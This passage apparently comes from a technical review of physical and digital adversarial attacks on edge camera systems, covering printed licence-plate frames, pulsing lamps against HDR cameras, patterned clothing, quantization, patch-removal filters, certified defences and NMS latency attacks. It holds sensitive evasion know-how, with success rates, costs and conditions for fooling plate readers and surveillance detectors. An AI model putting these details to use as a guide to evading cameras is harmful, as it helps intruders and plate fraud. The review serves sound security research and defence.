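In *Street-Legal Physical-World Adversarial Rim for License Plates*, Kalidasu and Ganapathy (2026) tested the same pattern digitally and in print. They attacked fast-alpr, an open-source plate reader in which one network finds the plate and a second reads the characters. Their pattern is a printed frame that surrounds the plate without covering any of it. They argue that the frame is therefore legal in Texas, where stickers and coverings on the plate are not.

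This was a white-box attack tailored to a single car and plate. The researchers photographed the car 300 times, used 240 of the pictures to optimise the frame, and had a print shop produce it for about $50. AI coding assistants wrote all the code. One version was meant to stop the plate reader from reading the number correctly, and the other to make it output a chosen number that differed from the real one by two characters.

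| | Disruption frame | Impersonation frame |
|---|---|---|
| Fall in correct reads, digital | 72.5% | 56.7% |
| Fall in correct reads, printed | 49.2% | 39.8% |
| Reader outputs the chosen number, digital | – | 15.9% |
| Reader outputs the chosen number, printed | – | 13.8% |

The printed frames were about two-thirds as effective as the digital ones at preventing correct reads. Printing reduced the success of impersonation less, but impersonation rarely worked in either form. For the photographs taken at ground level, the researchers used a larger plate detector than the one they had optimised the frames against, because the smaller one missed too many distant plates even without a frame. The change of detector may explain part of the gap between the printed and digital results.

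The researchers also tested how much the parts of the optimisation matter. In the digital test, the number of correct reads nearly doubled when they removed the term that favours smooth patterns, and slightly more than doubled when they stopped adjusting the frame to the plate's angle in each training photograph.

The printed disruption frame cut correct reads by 60.0% in full sun but increased them by 35% at night with a camera flash. Plates reflect a flash straight back, so the plate stood out against the dark frame. Kalidasu and Ganapathy had also optimised the frame so that the detector would draw its box around it, and they think this helped the software find the plate. A frame on reflective material might avoid the problem, but they did not try one. They also left infrared cameras to future work, which is an important gap because plate readers often use infrared light at night.

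Earlier attacks on plate readers had higher success rates, mostly in digital tests. Kalidasu and Ganapathy list four that prevented correct reading in 85 to 97% of cases. One of them, by Zhang and colleagues, also used a frame and reached 95.6% digitally, but its physical test was a single photograph in ideal conditions. Zha and colleagues did much better outdoors, with a physical impersonation rate of 91.4%. They used an electronic device to project spots of light onto the plate, which is more complicated than using a poster and illegal in Texas.

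### Pulsed light

An attacker can also interfere with the image before it reaches the detector. Many cameras use high dynamic range (HDR), which combines several exposures of the same scene. Short exposures preserve detail in bright areas, and long ones preserve it in dark areas. If the camera takes them one after another, the lighting must stay roughly constant between exposures for HDR to work.

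Domeke, Kühr and colleagues (2026), in *Lights, Camera, Attack*, disturbed this process by pointing a rapidly pulsing lamp at the camera. The extra light in exposure b is:

Q_b = E × (time for which the lamp is on during exposure b)

An attacker can use a pulsing lamp to disrupt a camera that merges several exposures into one image. One commercial sensor takes exposures of about 0.8, 6.25 and 50 milliseconds. The longest can catch several pulses while the shortest catches none, so the exposures no longer match and the merged image may be too dark, too bright or low in contrast. The attacker does not need to know anything about the detector or synchronise the lamp exactly with the camera.

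The team tested seven cameras in dim light with a 2-watt lamp two metres away. On a Wyze Battery Cam Pro, 33.7% of frames under a pulsing lamp were at least 80% darker than the same scene under a steady lamp. But an intruder would care more about the comparison with no lamp. The median brightness was 11.2 without a lamp, 68.2 with a steady lamp and 9.0 with a pulsing one, so the typical frame was only about 20% darker with the pulsing lamp than with no lamp.

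The Wyze camera also switched on its own spotlight or infrared light in all 10 trials with the pulsing lamp, and in none of the 20 trials with steady or irregularly flashing light. Domeke and colleagues think the camera treated the scene as too dark. They suggest that the camera's lights could weaken the attack.

Other cameras reacted differently. On an inexpensive onn-brand indoor camera, the contrast between a target and its background fell by 48.8%, although the picture as a whole hardly darkened. Two others mainly produced brighter pictures than under a steady lamp. On a camera without HDR, 27.0% of frames were at least 50% darker than under a steady lamp, so merging exposures can't be the only cause.

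Distance and daylight limit the attack. In simulations with a stronger 12-watt lamp, the effect dropped sharply beyond about 10 metres, and in daytime it stayed below about 8% even at two metres. Domeke and colleagues did not test whether the attack made a surveillance camera's detector miss people. In a separate trial with a driver-assistance camera in a parked car, the image of a traffic cone lost at least half its brightness in 23% of frames, but a pedestrian's image became brighter.

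As a defence, the researchers propose discarding any exposure whose brightness doesn't fit, then merging the rest. In simulation, this caught all 756 corrupted exposures and cut the median brightness error from 60.46% to 12.60%. They tested only cases where just the long exposure was corrupted. Their unoptimised prototype added about 109 milliseconds per frame, more than three times what a node has at 30 frames a second. A camera maker would therefore have to build a much faster version into the image processor.

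### Distance, movement and infrared

There is good evidence for sceptics' argument that patterns which work on a computer fail on the street. *Physical Adversarial Attacks for Surveillance* (2023), a survey, describes a purely digital test in which a patch by Liu and colleagues reduced a YOLO detector's mean average precision from 65.70% to 0.02%. *REAP* (2023) placed patches on images of more than 14,000 traffic signs with realistic angles and lighting. It found that patches may be less dangerous than researchers had believed, and that success in simpler simulations did not predict success under these conditions. Traffic signs are flat and rigid, so patterns on clothing probably face further difficulties.

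A printed patch loses detail in the image as it gets farther from the camera. If a pedestrian 50 centimetres across is 10 pixels wide after the node has shrunk the frame, a 40-centimetre patch covers only about 8 × 8 pixels, and any finer detail is lost before the detector runs. Large repeating shapes survive better than fine ones, but they give the optimiser fewer ways to influence the detector's score.

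Movement makes printed clothing less reliable at misleading cameras because fabric folds and stretches, and people turn away from the camera. Researchers can include these changes when optimising a pattern, but each added condition makes it harder to find one pattern that works in all of them. A review described in VentureBeat's *Study finds that few researchers thoroughly test adversarial attacks on surveillance AI* (2020) found that clothing studies rarely varied the wearer's height and weight or how they wore the garment.

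Printed patterns may also fail against infrared cameras. Many security cameras switch to near-infrared at night, and inks that look very different in daylight can reflect near-infrared light almost equally, so the pattern may fade or disappear. Thermal cameras record body heat, which an ordinary printed shirt does not hide.

Physical attacks are still possible. The plate frame halved the number of correct reads, and its effect depended little on the viewing angle. The objection applies more to clothing meant to work on any camera than to an attacker who knows the model, the camera's position and the time of day.

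### Staying hidden for a whole passage

Most of these studies count single pictures, but a camera films a passer-by many times. Suppose a pattern hides its wearer in a share h of frames. If each frame were independent of the others, the chance of staying hidden for n frames would be:

P(hidden throughout) = hⁿ

A pattern that hides a person in 73.5% of frames, the rate Thys and colleagues achieved digitally, has less than a 5% chance of hiding them for ten frames in a row. Someone who takes ten seconds to cross the view of a node that analyses 15 frames a second appears in 150 frames. To have an even chance of avoiding detection in all of them, they would need a pattern that works in 99.5% of frames.

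Consecutive video frames look almost the same, so their results are not independent. A pattern that works in one frame will probably work in the next, and failures cluster when the wearer turns or the light changes. The true chance that it works in all n frames therefore lies somewhere between hⁿ and h, and measuring it requires a test with moving people.

The attacker may not have to avoid every detection either. To reduce false alarms, a tracker may ignore an object until the detector has found it in several consecutive frames. If it requires three, the same pattern gives the wearer about a 12% chance of crossing all 150 frames without starting a track, again assuming independence. If a rule requires someone to stay for a minute, the tracker could even follow the attacker for a while, provided that it then lost them for long enough to reset the timer.

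Plate readers are harder to mislead, because one correct reading can be enough. A car at 50 km/h covers 15 metres in about 1.1 seconds, so a node recording 15 images a second captures about 16 of them. Suppose the reader normally gets 80% of images right and the printed plate frame halves that to 40%. If errors are independent between images, the chance of at least one correct reading is still above 99.9%. With only two images, it falls to 64%, so a camera that takes very few pictures of each car is much easier to mislead.

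The software also has to choose among several readings of the same plate. Under the same 80% assumption, about 48% of readings with the impersonation frame would be correct and 13.8% would give the chosen false number. A system that takes the most common reading would usually still get the right plate, but one that acts on any single match with a list of wanted cars could raise a false alarm.

An attacker can create a false object with a pattern that usually fails. A pattern that produces a phantom person in only 10% of frames would almost certainly do so at least once in 150 frames. If the tracker requires three detections in a row, the chance drops to about one in eight, but the stricter rule also makes it easier for real people to stay hidden.

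A convincing test would count alarms per passage, with different people wearing the pattern, a black garment of the same cut and their ordinary clothes, by day and by night. It would need many passages, because even if ten people in a row crossed without an alarm, the true alarm rate could be as high as 26% at the 95% confidence level.

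## How limited computing power affects robustness and defences

The second premise, about limited computing power, consists of two claims. The first is that a compressed model, which is smaller or less precise, is easier to fool. The second is that the device has no computing power left for a defence. Published measurements support the second claim better than the first.

### What rounding does to an attack

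Quantization rounds the numbers in a model to multiples of a fixed step s. The chip stores only the multiple, q:

q = round(x / s), which the chip reads back as s · q

With a step of 0.02, the value 0.413 is 20.65 steps, so the chip stores 21 and reads it back as 0.42. An 8-bit integer can take 256 values, which cover a range of only about 5.1 at this step. The chip clips anything outside that range to the nearest limit. Engineers can convert a model this way after training, or simulate the rounding during training so that the model adapts to it.

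Suppose a chip rounds values inside the network to the nearest 0.02, so 0.413 becomes 0.42. If an attacker's change to the picture raises the original value by 0.005, to 0.418, it still rounds to 0.42 and the change disappears. If the attacker raises it by 0.03, to 0.443, it rounds to 0.44 and most of the change survives. Rounding can also enlarge small changes near a rounding boundary. For example, 0.429 rounds down to 0.42 and 0.431 rounds up to 0.44, so a change of 0.002 becomes ten times larger.

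Attackers can also combine small changes across many inputs, because a layer adds up many products before it rounds the result. If a hundred inputs each rise by one step of 0.02 and each has a weight of 0.1, the sum rises by 0.2, or ten steps. Rounding also erases little of the attack in the picture itself if an 8-bit model keeps the usual pixel scale at its input, because an attack that can change each pixel by up to 8 levels can then move it by eight full steps.

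Rounding can make a model look safer than it is because it hides the gradient. A graph of the rounded value against the original is a staircase, and its slope is zero on the flat parts and undefined at the jumps, so an attacker can't use it to work out how to change the input. This effect, called gradient masking, blocks one way of finding adversarial examples but doesn't remove them.

Huckelberry and colleagues cite a study by Costa and Pinto in which two attacks that read the model's confidence scores cut the accuracy of a full-precision image classifier by 63.6 and 82.2 percentage points, but that of its 8-bit version by only 0 and 5.2. Two other attacks, which use only the predicted label, cut the 8-bit version's accuracy by 81.0 and 74.5 points, about as much as at full precision. However, they had to alter the images more to do so, with a largest change to a pixel of 0.08 on a scale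 from 0 to 1, compared with 0.01 and 0.03 at full precision. Rounding the model to 8 bits therefore gave some protection against very small changes, but much less than the first two attacks suggest.

### Attacks on compressed classifiers

An attacker can get around the stepped outputs of a quantised model by calculating gradients on a full-precision imitation of it. Huckelberry and colleagues did this using imitations they had trained on 50,000 queries. They made adversarial examples from 1,000 test images, with a perturbation budget of 8, and tested them on 8-bit and full-precision versions of the target models.

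On the ten-category task, the stronger, many-step method lowered accuracy by 47.3 points at 8 bits and 44.6 points at full precision. On the person task, it lowered accuracy by 10.4 and 12.1 points respectively, while a single-step method lowered it by 12.7 and 11.0. The examples transferred about equally well to both versions, whereas earlier work had suggested that they transfer poorly to quantized models. The paper describes its attack as specific to quantized hardware, but the attack seems to work about equally well on both versions and to stand out at 8 bits because some competing methods fail there.

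These were small changes spread over the whole picture. For patches, the main evidence comes from *Breaking the Limits of Quantization-Aware Defenses* (Guesmi, Ouni and Shafique, 2025). The researchers made patches on full-precision classifiers and tested them on other classifiers at several levels of precision. A patch made on ResNet-20 misled a full-precision ResNet-56 on 84.2% of pictures, an 8-bit version on 79.6% and a 2-bit version on 75.2%. Against VGG-19, which has a quite different design, the rates were 78.8%, 74.5% and 70.2%. The researchers attribute this to the way a patch changes a few pixels by a large amount, so rounding hardly affects it.

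Other results in the same paper vary more. One type of patch misled VGG-16 on 95.8% of pictures at full precision but on only 41.8% after the model was converted to 8 bits, while its success rate against ResNet-56 fell only from 84.4% to 82.4%. On larger photographs, another patch's success rate against ResNet-34 fell from 99.3% at full precision to 56.3% at 2 bits, so the claim that patches succeed more than 70% of the time even at 2 bits holds for only some of the tests. Lower precision can more than halve the success rate of a patch made on the full-precision model, although an attacker who knows the precision could presumably make the patch on a quantized copy instead.

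All these results concern classifiers, which assign one label to a whole picture. For detectors, *Transferable Physical-World Adversarial Patches Against Pedestrian Detection Models* (2026) reports that patches made on one YOLO detector also work on other YOLO versions and on Faster R-CNN. These patches clearly improve on those of Thys and colleagues, which transferred poorly to Faster R-CNN. But the test covered different detector designs without varying their numerical precision.

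### Bad weather and small detectors

Compression can also weaken a model without any attack. In *Recti-Q*, Yaghoubi Araghi, Pilevar and Lin (2026) stored the weights of image classifiers at 4 bits and tested them on ordinary and degraded pictures. The accuracy of DeiT-Small, a transformer, fell only from 79.9% to 78.9% on ordinary pictures. It fell from 39.5% to 33.8% on pictures with severely altered contrast, and by about 4 points on three kinds of noise. These were the worst cases in the study, and many others were milder.

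The difference was much larger at 3 bits. Accuracy on clear pictures was still 73.6%, but average accuracy on the same four kinds of degraded picture was 12.1%, compared with 34.0% at full precision. A supplier who tested only on clear pictures would miss most of this loss of accuracy, and an intruder could exploit it by waiting for fog or darkness.

ResNet-50 seemed to do much better, losing only 0.15 points on one kind of noise. However, its file shrank only from 97.8 to 91.0 MB, so most of its numbers can't have been stored at 4 bits. The result is therefore weak evidence of how well networks of this type tolerate strong compression.

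Recti-Q proposes a repair of the same name, which leaves the compressed network unchanged and trains a small correction to the last layer, using only ordinary images. The correction recovered 2.7 of the 5.6 accuracy points lost on images with altered contrast, but at most 0.4 of the roughly 4 points lost on each kind of noise. The smallest version is 6 KB, so a supplier could send it over even a slow mobile connection. On ResNet-50, the correction raised accuracy under noise by 7.4 points, although quantization had lowered it by only 0.15, so the correction seems to do more than undo rounding errors.

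Karimov, Imani and Kazakov (2025) provide similar evidence for detectors in *Quantization Robustness to Input Degradations for Object Detection*. They tested five sizes of the YOLO12 detector on a desktop GPU, using clear images and images with added noise, blur and other faults. The table compares the mean average precision of the smallest and largest sizes. Its noise figures are calculated from the paper's reported percentage losses.

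| YOLO12 version | Precision | Clear pictures | Medium noise | Time per picture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest | full | 40.5% | 16.5% | 3.8 ms |
| Smallest | 8-bit | 33.3% | 13.1% | 2.6 ms |
| Largest | full | 55.1% | 40.1% | 61.3 ms |
| Largest | 8-bit | 52.0% | 34.0% | 18.4 ms |

Under noise, a detector's size matters far more than whether its numbers are rounded to 8 bits. At full precision, the smallest detector scores about 24 points lower than the largest, while converting either one to 8 bits lowers its score by 3 to 6 points. Blur affected the 8-bit and full-precision versions about equally at most sizes. Karimov and colleagues also tried using degraded pictures to choose the rounding steps, but this helped consistently only with the largest detector.

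On this GPU, 16-bit numbers gave almost full accuracy and were slightly faster than 8-bit ones, so the only benefit of converting to 8 bits was a smaller file. Camera designers often can't choose 16-bit numbers because, according to Huckelberry and colleagues, most accelerators for very small devices, including Google's Coral Edge TPU, run only quantized networks.

Pruning, another way to compress a model, removes weights or groups of weights that contribute little to the output. It saves time if the chip can skip the missing calculations. None of these studies tested pruned models, and the results for quantization may not apply to them, because pruning removes parts of the network while quantization only rounds its values.

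| Study | Type of model | Disturbance | Effect of lower precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guesmi and colleagues | Classifiers | Patches | Success falls slightly in some tests, by more than half in others |
| Huckelberry and colleagues | Classifiers | Small changes to all pixels | Little difference at 8 bits |
| Yaghoubi Araghi and colleagues | Classifiers | Noise and altered contrast | Up to 5.6 points lost at 4 bits |
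| Karimov and colleagues | Detectors | Noise and blur | More sensitive to noise at 8 bits, little change with blur |

This list does not include a printed patch attack on an 8-bit detector, the combination that matters most for a street camera. The two attack studies found no sign that quantization makes a model easier to fool, and in some cases it made the attack harder. The evidence for the first claim comes instead from difficult images and small networks. Random noise is not an attack, but a detector that barely recognises a pedestrian in the rain can probably be made to miss them with a smaller perturbation.

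### Adversarial training

A supplier can strengthen a model before it reaches the camera by training it on adversarial examples. In the notation used earlier, with θ for the model's parameters, adversarial training solves this problem:

minimise over θ the average of [ max L(f(x + δ), y) over δ, subject to ‖δ‖ ≤ ε ]

Adversarial training first attacks the model by searching for the change to each training picture that causes the largest error. It then adjusts the parameters so that the model gives the right answer despite the change. If each attack takes seven steps, training takes about eight times as much computing as usual. This training happens in a data centre, and the finished model is no larger or slower than one trained the usual way.

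Adversarial training can make a model less accurate on ordinary pictures. *Report on adversarial, context-aware and anomaly detection techniques* (Pikoulis, Mavrokefalidis and Lalos, 2026), from GuardAI, an EU-funded project on the security of edge AI, gives figures for a ten-category image classifier. Adversarial training raised the classifier's accuracy under a many-step attack from 0 to 54.2%, but lowered its accuracy on ordinary pictures from 93.8% to 86.0%. Its accuracy was only 7.2% against a different attack that it had not been trained on.

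Quantization can undo part of the benefit of adversarial training. In one test by Guesmi and colleagues, an adversarially trained classifier was 74.5% accurate under attack. Converting it to lower precision after training reduced this to 62.9%, while simulating the rounding during training kept it at 68.6%. Converting after training also reduced accuracy on ordinary pictures by a similar amount, so it seems to have damaged the model in general rather than its resistance to attack in particular. A supplier should still test the version that will run on the camera.

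Training against small pixel changes does not prepare a model for patches, so researchers also train on pictures that contain patches. This training cut one patch's success rate from 81.6% to 40.6% on a classifier with simulated rounding. But when Guesmi and colleagues made the patch at a precision not used in training, the success rate rose to 71.4%.

The paper's own method, QADT-R, tries to prevent this kind of overfitting by generating patches inside quantized models, picking a new precision at random for each training step (32, 8, 5, 4 or 2 bits), and adding random noise to the gradients. On an 8-bit classifier, it cut the patches' success rate to 24.2%, or 26.7% for unfamiliar patches, compared with 46.7% and 73.7% under ordinary patch training. Accuracy on images without patches was 84.3%, 3.5 points lower than with no defence. On larger photographs, the loss was 1.5 points.

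It is unclear whether low precision makes QADT-R more or less robust to patches. In one set of results, patch success falls from 28.5% to 19.3% as precision drops from 32 to 2 bits, but in another, for the complete method on the same pictures, it rises from 24.8% to 31.3%. Gradient noise during training could also mask the model's gradients without making it more robust. The main tests vary the patch's size, structure and precision, but they don't include an attack designed to get around the training method.

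Adversarial training suits edge nodes better than any defence that runs on the device, because it adds no processing time per frame. Its main drawback is probably that a camera supplier has to repeat the training for each chip family.

### Filters that remove the patch

A filter tries to find and erase the patch before the detector processes the picture. Zheng, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors*, compared nine such filters on 11 detectors, using patches designed to hide people. Without a defence, the detectors' average precision for people was 30.7%.

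| Filter | How it finds the patch | Average precision | Time per picture | If the attacker knows the filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAC | Small network trained on patches | 60.9% | 44 ms | Easily bypassed |
| NutNet | Generative model of normal pictures | 76.5% | 71 ms | More affected than DIFFender |
| DIFFender | Diffusion model, which adds and removes noise | 56.2% | about 12 s | Less affected than NutNet |
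| PAD | Large model that outlines every object | 76.1% | about 30 s | Largely unaffected |

Even SAC, the fastest, takes longer than the 33 milliseconds between frames. Among these four, the filters fast enough to consider are also easier for an informed attacker to bypass. Zheng and colleagues explain that an attacker can calculate gradients through a small filter network and the detector together, then optimise a patch that deceives both. PAD's large model makes those gradients hard to use, and DIFFender's random noise makes them unreliable.

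If the slow filters resist attacks mainly because their gradients are hard to follow, an attack that needs no gradients might still succeed, as the label-only attacks did on the 8-bit classifier. Two other filters in the comparison, Zmask and Jedi, have a better basis for their resistance because they look for properties that patches need to work, such as unusually strong activity inside the detector. An attacker who suppresses these properties also weakens the patch.

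The researchers then photographed printed patches from 3, 6 and 9 metres, at various angles and in different light. Filters that did well in digital tests generally did well here too, except PAD, which tended to mistake people for patches and erase them, hiding them as an intruder would want. All the defences did worst when the camera was within about 30 degrees of facing the patch directly.

Some weaknesses of these filters do not come from a lack of computing power. After Zheng and colleagues retrained SAC on a wider range of patches, average precision with an unfamiliar patch design rose from 4.2% to 71.3%. The retraining takes place in a data centre, and the filter should run no slower on the camera than before.

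Diffusion models can also clean the whole picture instead of searching for a patch. They add noise and then remove it step by step, which should also remove the attacker's changes. Pikoulis and colleagues timed the standard method on a Jetson Xavier NX, an older NVIDIA edge computer. It took 4.7 seconds for a tiny test picture and 214 seconds for a high-resolution face photograph. Their faster version, VisionGuard, uses fewer steps, and a variant with a smaller network reduced these times to 0.14 and 3.1 seconds.

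They also tested VisionGuard against an attack that estimates gradients through the cleaning process. On face photographs, the classifier was 78.4% accurate with VisionGuard and 55.7% accurate with the standard method. But the report attributes this gain to masked gradients, so it may not hold against an attack that doesn't use gradients. The cleaning can also remove useful detail. On aerial photographs, VisionGuard raised accuracy under a strong attack from 0% to 63.0%, but lowered accuracy on unaltered pictures from 87.1% to 70.9%.

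### PatchBlock on edge computers

*PatchBlock* (Chattopadhyay, Basit and colleagues, 2026) describes a filter designed for edge devices. The filter runs on the device's CPU, leaving the GPU free for the model, and doesn't require retraining the model.

PatchBlock first cuts the picture into windows about 50 pixels wide. It then measures how strongly the pixel values in each window are related to those in the neighbouring windows, using a quantity called mutual information:

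I(X; Y) = sum over x and y of p(x, y) · log [ p(x, y) / (p(x) · p(y)) ]

Here p(x, y) is the share of cases in which value x in one window occurs together with value y in the other, and p(x) and p(y) are the shares for each value separately. If the windows are unrelated, p(x, y) equals p(x) · p(y), so the logarithm and the mutual information are both zero. The researchers found that windows overlapping a patch have unusually high mutual information. Comparing each window only with its neighbours, instead of with the whole picture, cut this step from about 250 to 60 milliseconds on a laptop.

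PatchBlock then looks for outliers with an isolation forest, a set of decision trees that repeatedly split the windows into two groups. An unusual window ends up alone after only a few splits. PatchBlock chooses splits that separate the groups clearly, which is faster than splitting at random. It then simplifies the most unusual 1% of windows with singular value decomposition, which breaks a block of numbers into simple patterns ordered by importance. It keeps only enough patterns to retain 85–90% of the information, aiming to disrupt the patch while leaving normal content recognisable.

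The researchers tested PatchBlock on a laptop and two NVIDIA edge computers, the Jetson Orin and the smaller Orin Nano. These are the results on the Orin Nano:

| Task and model | No patch | Patch | Patch and PatchBlock | Added time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classification, VGG-19 | 78.15% | 0.70% | 65.45% | 0.317 s |
| Classification, ResNet-50 | 78.55% | 3.05% | 66.00% | 0.318 s |
| Classification, ViT-16 | 83.95% | 0.05% | 78.10% | 0.316 s |
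| Person detection, YOLOv4, INRIA pictures | 100% | 14.28% | 92.86% | 1.384 s |
| Person detection, YOLOv4, CASIA pictures | 100% | 17.07% | 100% | 1.352 s |

The recovery in accuracy was large and almost the same on all three machines. But the person-detection figures may come from very few examples. They would fit a test in which the detector, when attacked with the patch, found 2 of 14 people without PatchBlock and 13 of 14 with it. The paper also reports the first two columns for this task as accuracy and the third as average precision, a different measure.

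The paper calls the running times suitable for real-time use, which is hard to accept for traffic. PatchBlock took 1.384 seconds to clean one picture on the Jetson Orin Nano. In that time, a camera recording 30 frames a second takes about 41 more, and a car at 50 km/h travels 19 metres. The larger Jetson Orin took 0.782 seconds and the laptop 0.326. Running PatchBlock on the CPU doesn't remove the delay, because the GPU has to wait for the cleaned picture. The researchers process two to four pictures at once to shorten the wait. Even if four took no longer than one, the Orin Nano could clean only about three pictures a second, and each would still arrive 1.4 seconds late.

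PatchBlock used 15.83 joules per batch of pictures, compared with 20.57 for a similar filter called ODDR and 48.87 for Jedi. The Axis Q1728 typically draws 7.8 watts, so PatchBlock uses as much energy on one batch as the camera does in about two seconds. This comparison is rough because the researchers estimated energy use from the laptop's power sensors, and a chip built for cameras should use less. In a roadside cabinet with mains power, the delay would be a bigger problem than the energy use.

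Chattopadhyay and colleagues assume an attacker who knows both the model and the defence, which is the right assumption for a device that anyone can buy. However, they tested only three existing types of patch, none designed to evade PatchBlock. An informed attacker could try to optimise a patch so that its mutual information looks normal. It is not known whether such a patch would still fool the detector, but the comparison by Zheng and colleagues suggests that it might. One of the filters they tested detects abrupt changes between pixels, and attackers can bypass it by making the patch smoother.

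For now, PatchBlock seems more useful for checking occasional frames than for cleaning every frame. A node could run it, for example, when someone enters a closed area or on one frame every few seconds.

### Guarantees from repeated runs

Certified defences come with a mathematical proof that no patch within stated limits can defeat them, even if the attacker knows how the defence works. The basic idea is to blank out one part of the picture after another and run the detector on what remains each time. If a blanked part covers the whole patch, the patch can't influence that run, so a person the detector finds in that run stays detected whatever pattern the attacker has chosen.

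The proof requires extra computing time. In tests by Zheng and colleagues, the certified defence ObjectSeeker uses 30 dividing lines. On the Axis Q1728, 30 runs of the detector SSDLite MobileDet, at 21 milliseconds each, would take 0.63 seconds, or about 19 frames. The computing time also grows exponentially with the number of patches the defence must allow for, and a patterned jacket and trousers may count as several patches.

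The guarantee also doesn't mean that ObjectSeeker performs better against the patches researchers actually use. In a test with YOLOv3 as the detector and one patch on each picture, average precision was 32.2% without a defence, 69.2% with ObjectSeeker and 87.4% with NutNet. However, NutNet offers no guarantee, and a future patch might defeat it. For a street camera, the guarantee's limits on patch size and number are a more serious problem than ObjectSeeker's lower average precision, because the operator can't control how large or numerous the patterns on a passer-by are.

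### Comparing frames, cameras and models

An approach that takes less computing power is to check whether two models contradict each other. Pikoulis and colleagues compare a detector's output with that of a segmentation model, which labels every pixel. If the detector reports a car but most pixels inside its box are labelled "road", the two outputs are inconsistent. A low share of consistent boxes in a picture suggests a possible attack. Attacks often lowered this share even when the detector's accuracy remained fairly high.

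In these tests, the attacker optimised the disturbance against only one of the two tasks. The researchers say the most important next step is to test the check against an attacker who tries to fool both tasks in the same way. The check starts from the boxes that the detector reports, so a person whom the detector misses completely has no box to check. To catch a hiding attack, the system would have to search for areas labelled "person" that have no box. Running a second network also takes a lot of computing power, unless the product already uses segmentation or both tasks share most of their layers.

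Comparing successive frames adds almost no computation, because the tracker already does it. It can reveal an object that flickers in and out of detection, or a car that is classified as a chair for half a second. It's less useful against a printed pattern that consistently fools the model, which is what an attacker wants whether or not they know about the check.

Adding a second camera with a different view makes the system harder to fool, since a pattern on someone's chest is invisible from behind. The cameras need to exchange only bounding boxes and timestamps, which takes little bandwidth. If each camera misses a disguised person half the time and their errors are independent, both miss the person only a quarter of the time. But cameras with the same model tend to make the same mistakes, so both could miss the person close to half the time. Giving the cameras different models would make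 their errors less alike. Pikoulis and colleagues also propose an infrared camera as a fallback, which could help against inks that show up only in visible light.

An edge node can also send doubtful frames to a server with a larger detector and enough computing power for the slow filters. If it sends 5% of its frames, it keeps most of the bandwidth savings. However, it is hard to decide which frames are doubtful. If the node forwards a frame whenever it contains a detection with a confidence score between 0.3 and 0.5, an attacker who has studied the same camera can aim for a score below 0.3, and the node will treat the street as empty. An attacker could also flood the server by using a pattern that produces many doubtful detections.

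Choosing frames at random avoids the first problem, because the attacker can't influence the choice. A node that analyses 15 frames a second and forwards one in 150 sends a frame about every ten seconds, so someone who takes ten seconds to cross the view would appear in one forwarded frame on average. The server could spend several seconds analysing that frame, which is fast enough to alert a guard to an intruder but much too slow to control a traffic light. A pattern that also fools the server's detector would still get through, so the server should use a different model from the camera's and at least one filter that the camera can't run.

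## Attacks that make the system too slow

Most of the filters described above would make an edge node too slow for live traffic. An attacker can cause the same problem deliberately with a latency attack, an input designed to make the system respond too late. *Deep Learning Latency Attacks and Defenses* (Gu, Gao and colleagues, 2026) contrasts this with flooding a network, where the attacker sends more requests than the network can handle and the operator can respond by limiting the number accepted. A latency attack can work with a single picture of ordinary size that requires far more computation than others. A camera under attack still delivers its usual 30 frames a second, so limiting incoming data would not help.

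A latency attack aims to delay the detector's results, while a hiding or false-object attack aims to make them wrong. Under a latency attack, the detector may still find every real car, but too late. The two effects often occur together because attackers usually create the extra work by making the detector report objects that don't exist.

### Why NMS can take so long

The neural network in a typical detector does the same number of calculations for every picture of a given size, so the attacker gains little by targeting it. NMS, which removes duplicate boxes, is different because its work depends on how many boxes it receives. In the worst case no box overlaps another enough to be a duplicate, and NMS has to compare every pair:

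number of pairs = n × (n − 1) / 2

With n = 100 candidate boxes, there are 4,950 pairs to compare. YOLOv5 can produce up to 25,200 candidates for a 640 × 640 pixel image, or about 317.5 million pairs. That is 252 times as many candidates but about 64,000 times as many comparisons.

Ordinary pictures stay far below this limit because the software discards boxes below a confidence threshold before NMS starts. In the examples listed in *Overload* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2023), unaltered photographs left between 0 and 234 candidate boxes. An attacker therefore tries to raise as many boxes as possible above the threshold.

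A graphics processor makes many comparisons at once, so a moderate increase hardly matters. Chen and colleagues approximate the time as:

T ≈ T_base if n ≤ N, and T ≈ a · n² if n > N

T_base is a fixed minimum, and a and N depend largely on the processor. One altered picture produced 4,098 candidates but took only 18.7 milliseconds in total, compared with about 16.4 milliseconds for a typical unaltered picture. A serious slowdown requires many thousands of false boxes.

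### Phantom Sponges and Overload

Shapira, Zolfi and colleagues (2022) presented the first latency attack on a complete detection system in *Phantom Sponges*. They optimised a single pattern that an attacker can add to every frame of a video. The optimisation favours patterns that create more boxes above the confidence threshold, make the boxes smaller and less overlapping, and preserve the original detections so that the attack goes unnoticed for longer. Their preferred pattern increased processing time by 45%, and the detector still found 77% of the original objects. In a video test, the frame rate fell from about 40 to 16 frames per second. Random noise of the same strength did not slow the system.

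Overload, published in 2024, drops the other two goals and concentrates on raising confidence scores. It divides the picture into a grid and focuses on cells that still have few boxes. Chen and colleagues tested it with YOLOv5s, a small detector, on 1,000 photographs and an NVIDIA Jetson NX edge computer. The median time rose about 13-fold:

| | Unaltered pictures | Overload |
|---|---|---|
| Median time per picture | 16.4 ms | 217.8 ms |
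| Pictures per second | 61 | 4.6 |
| Distance a car travels in that time at 50 km/h | 0.23 m | 3.0 m |

The effect on a traffic camera would depend on whether the node skips or queues the frames it can't process in time. If it skips them, each result is only about a fifth of a second late. A car crossing 15 metres of road at 50 km/h would still appear in about five analysed frames, usually enough to read its plate. If the node queues every frame, a ten-second attack at 30 frames a second would leave about 250 altered frames waiting, and these alone would take another 55 seconds to process.

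Overload also provides some of the clearest evidence that limited computing power makes an attack worse. When Chen and colleagues fed only altered pictures through a complete processing pipeline, the time per picture rose tenfold on the Jetson edge computer, from 23 to 230 milliseconds, but only about 3.4-fold on an A100 data-centre GPU, from 16 to 54 milliseconds.

Overload calculates a new alteration for each picture. Altering a batch of 16 pictures took about three minutes on a large GPU, or 11 seconds per picture, which is far too slow for live video. Using a single pattern for all frames, as in *Phantom Sponges*, is more practical but usually weaker.

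### Do these slowdowns occur in real products?

*Latency NMS Attacks* (Monteuuis, Chen and Petit, 2025) tested published attacks in realistic set-ups and concluded that "in their current form, NMS latency attacks are just fantasy". The attacks did not produce the claimed delays or transfer to other models, even within the same family. According to the survey by Gu, Gao and colleagues, the universal patterns also failed to transfer from one set of driving pictures to another.

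The attack's failure to transfer to other models is a serious obstacle for an outsider, but less so for someone who has bought the same camera and extracted its model. Overload also worked on 8-bit versions of the detector, the format most camera chips use.

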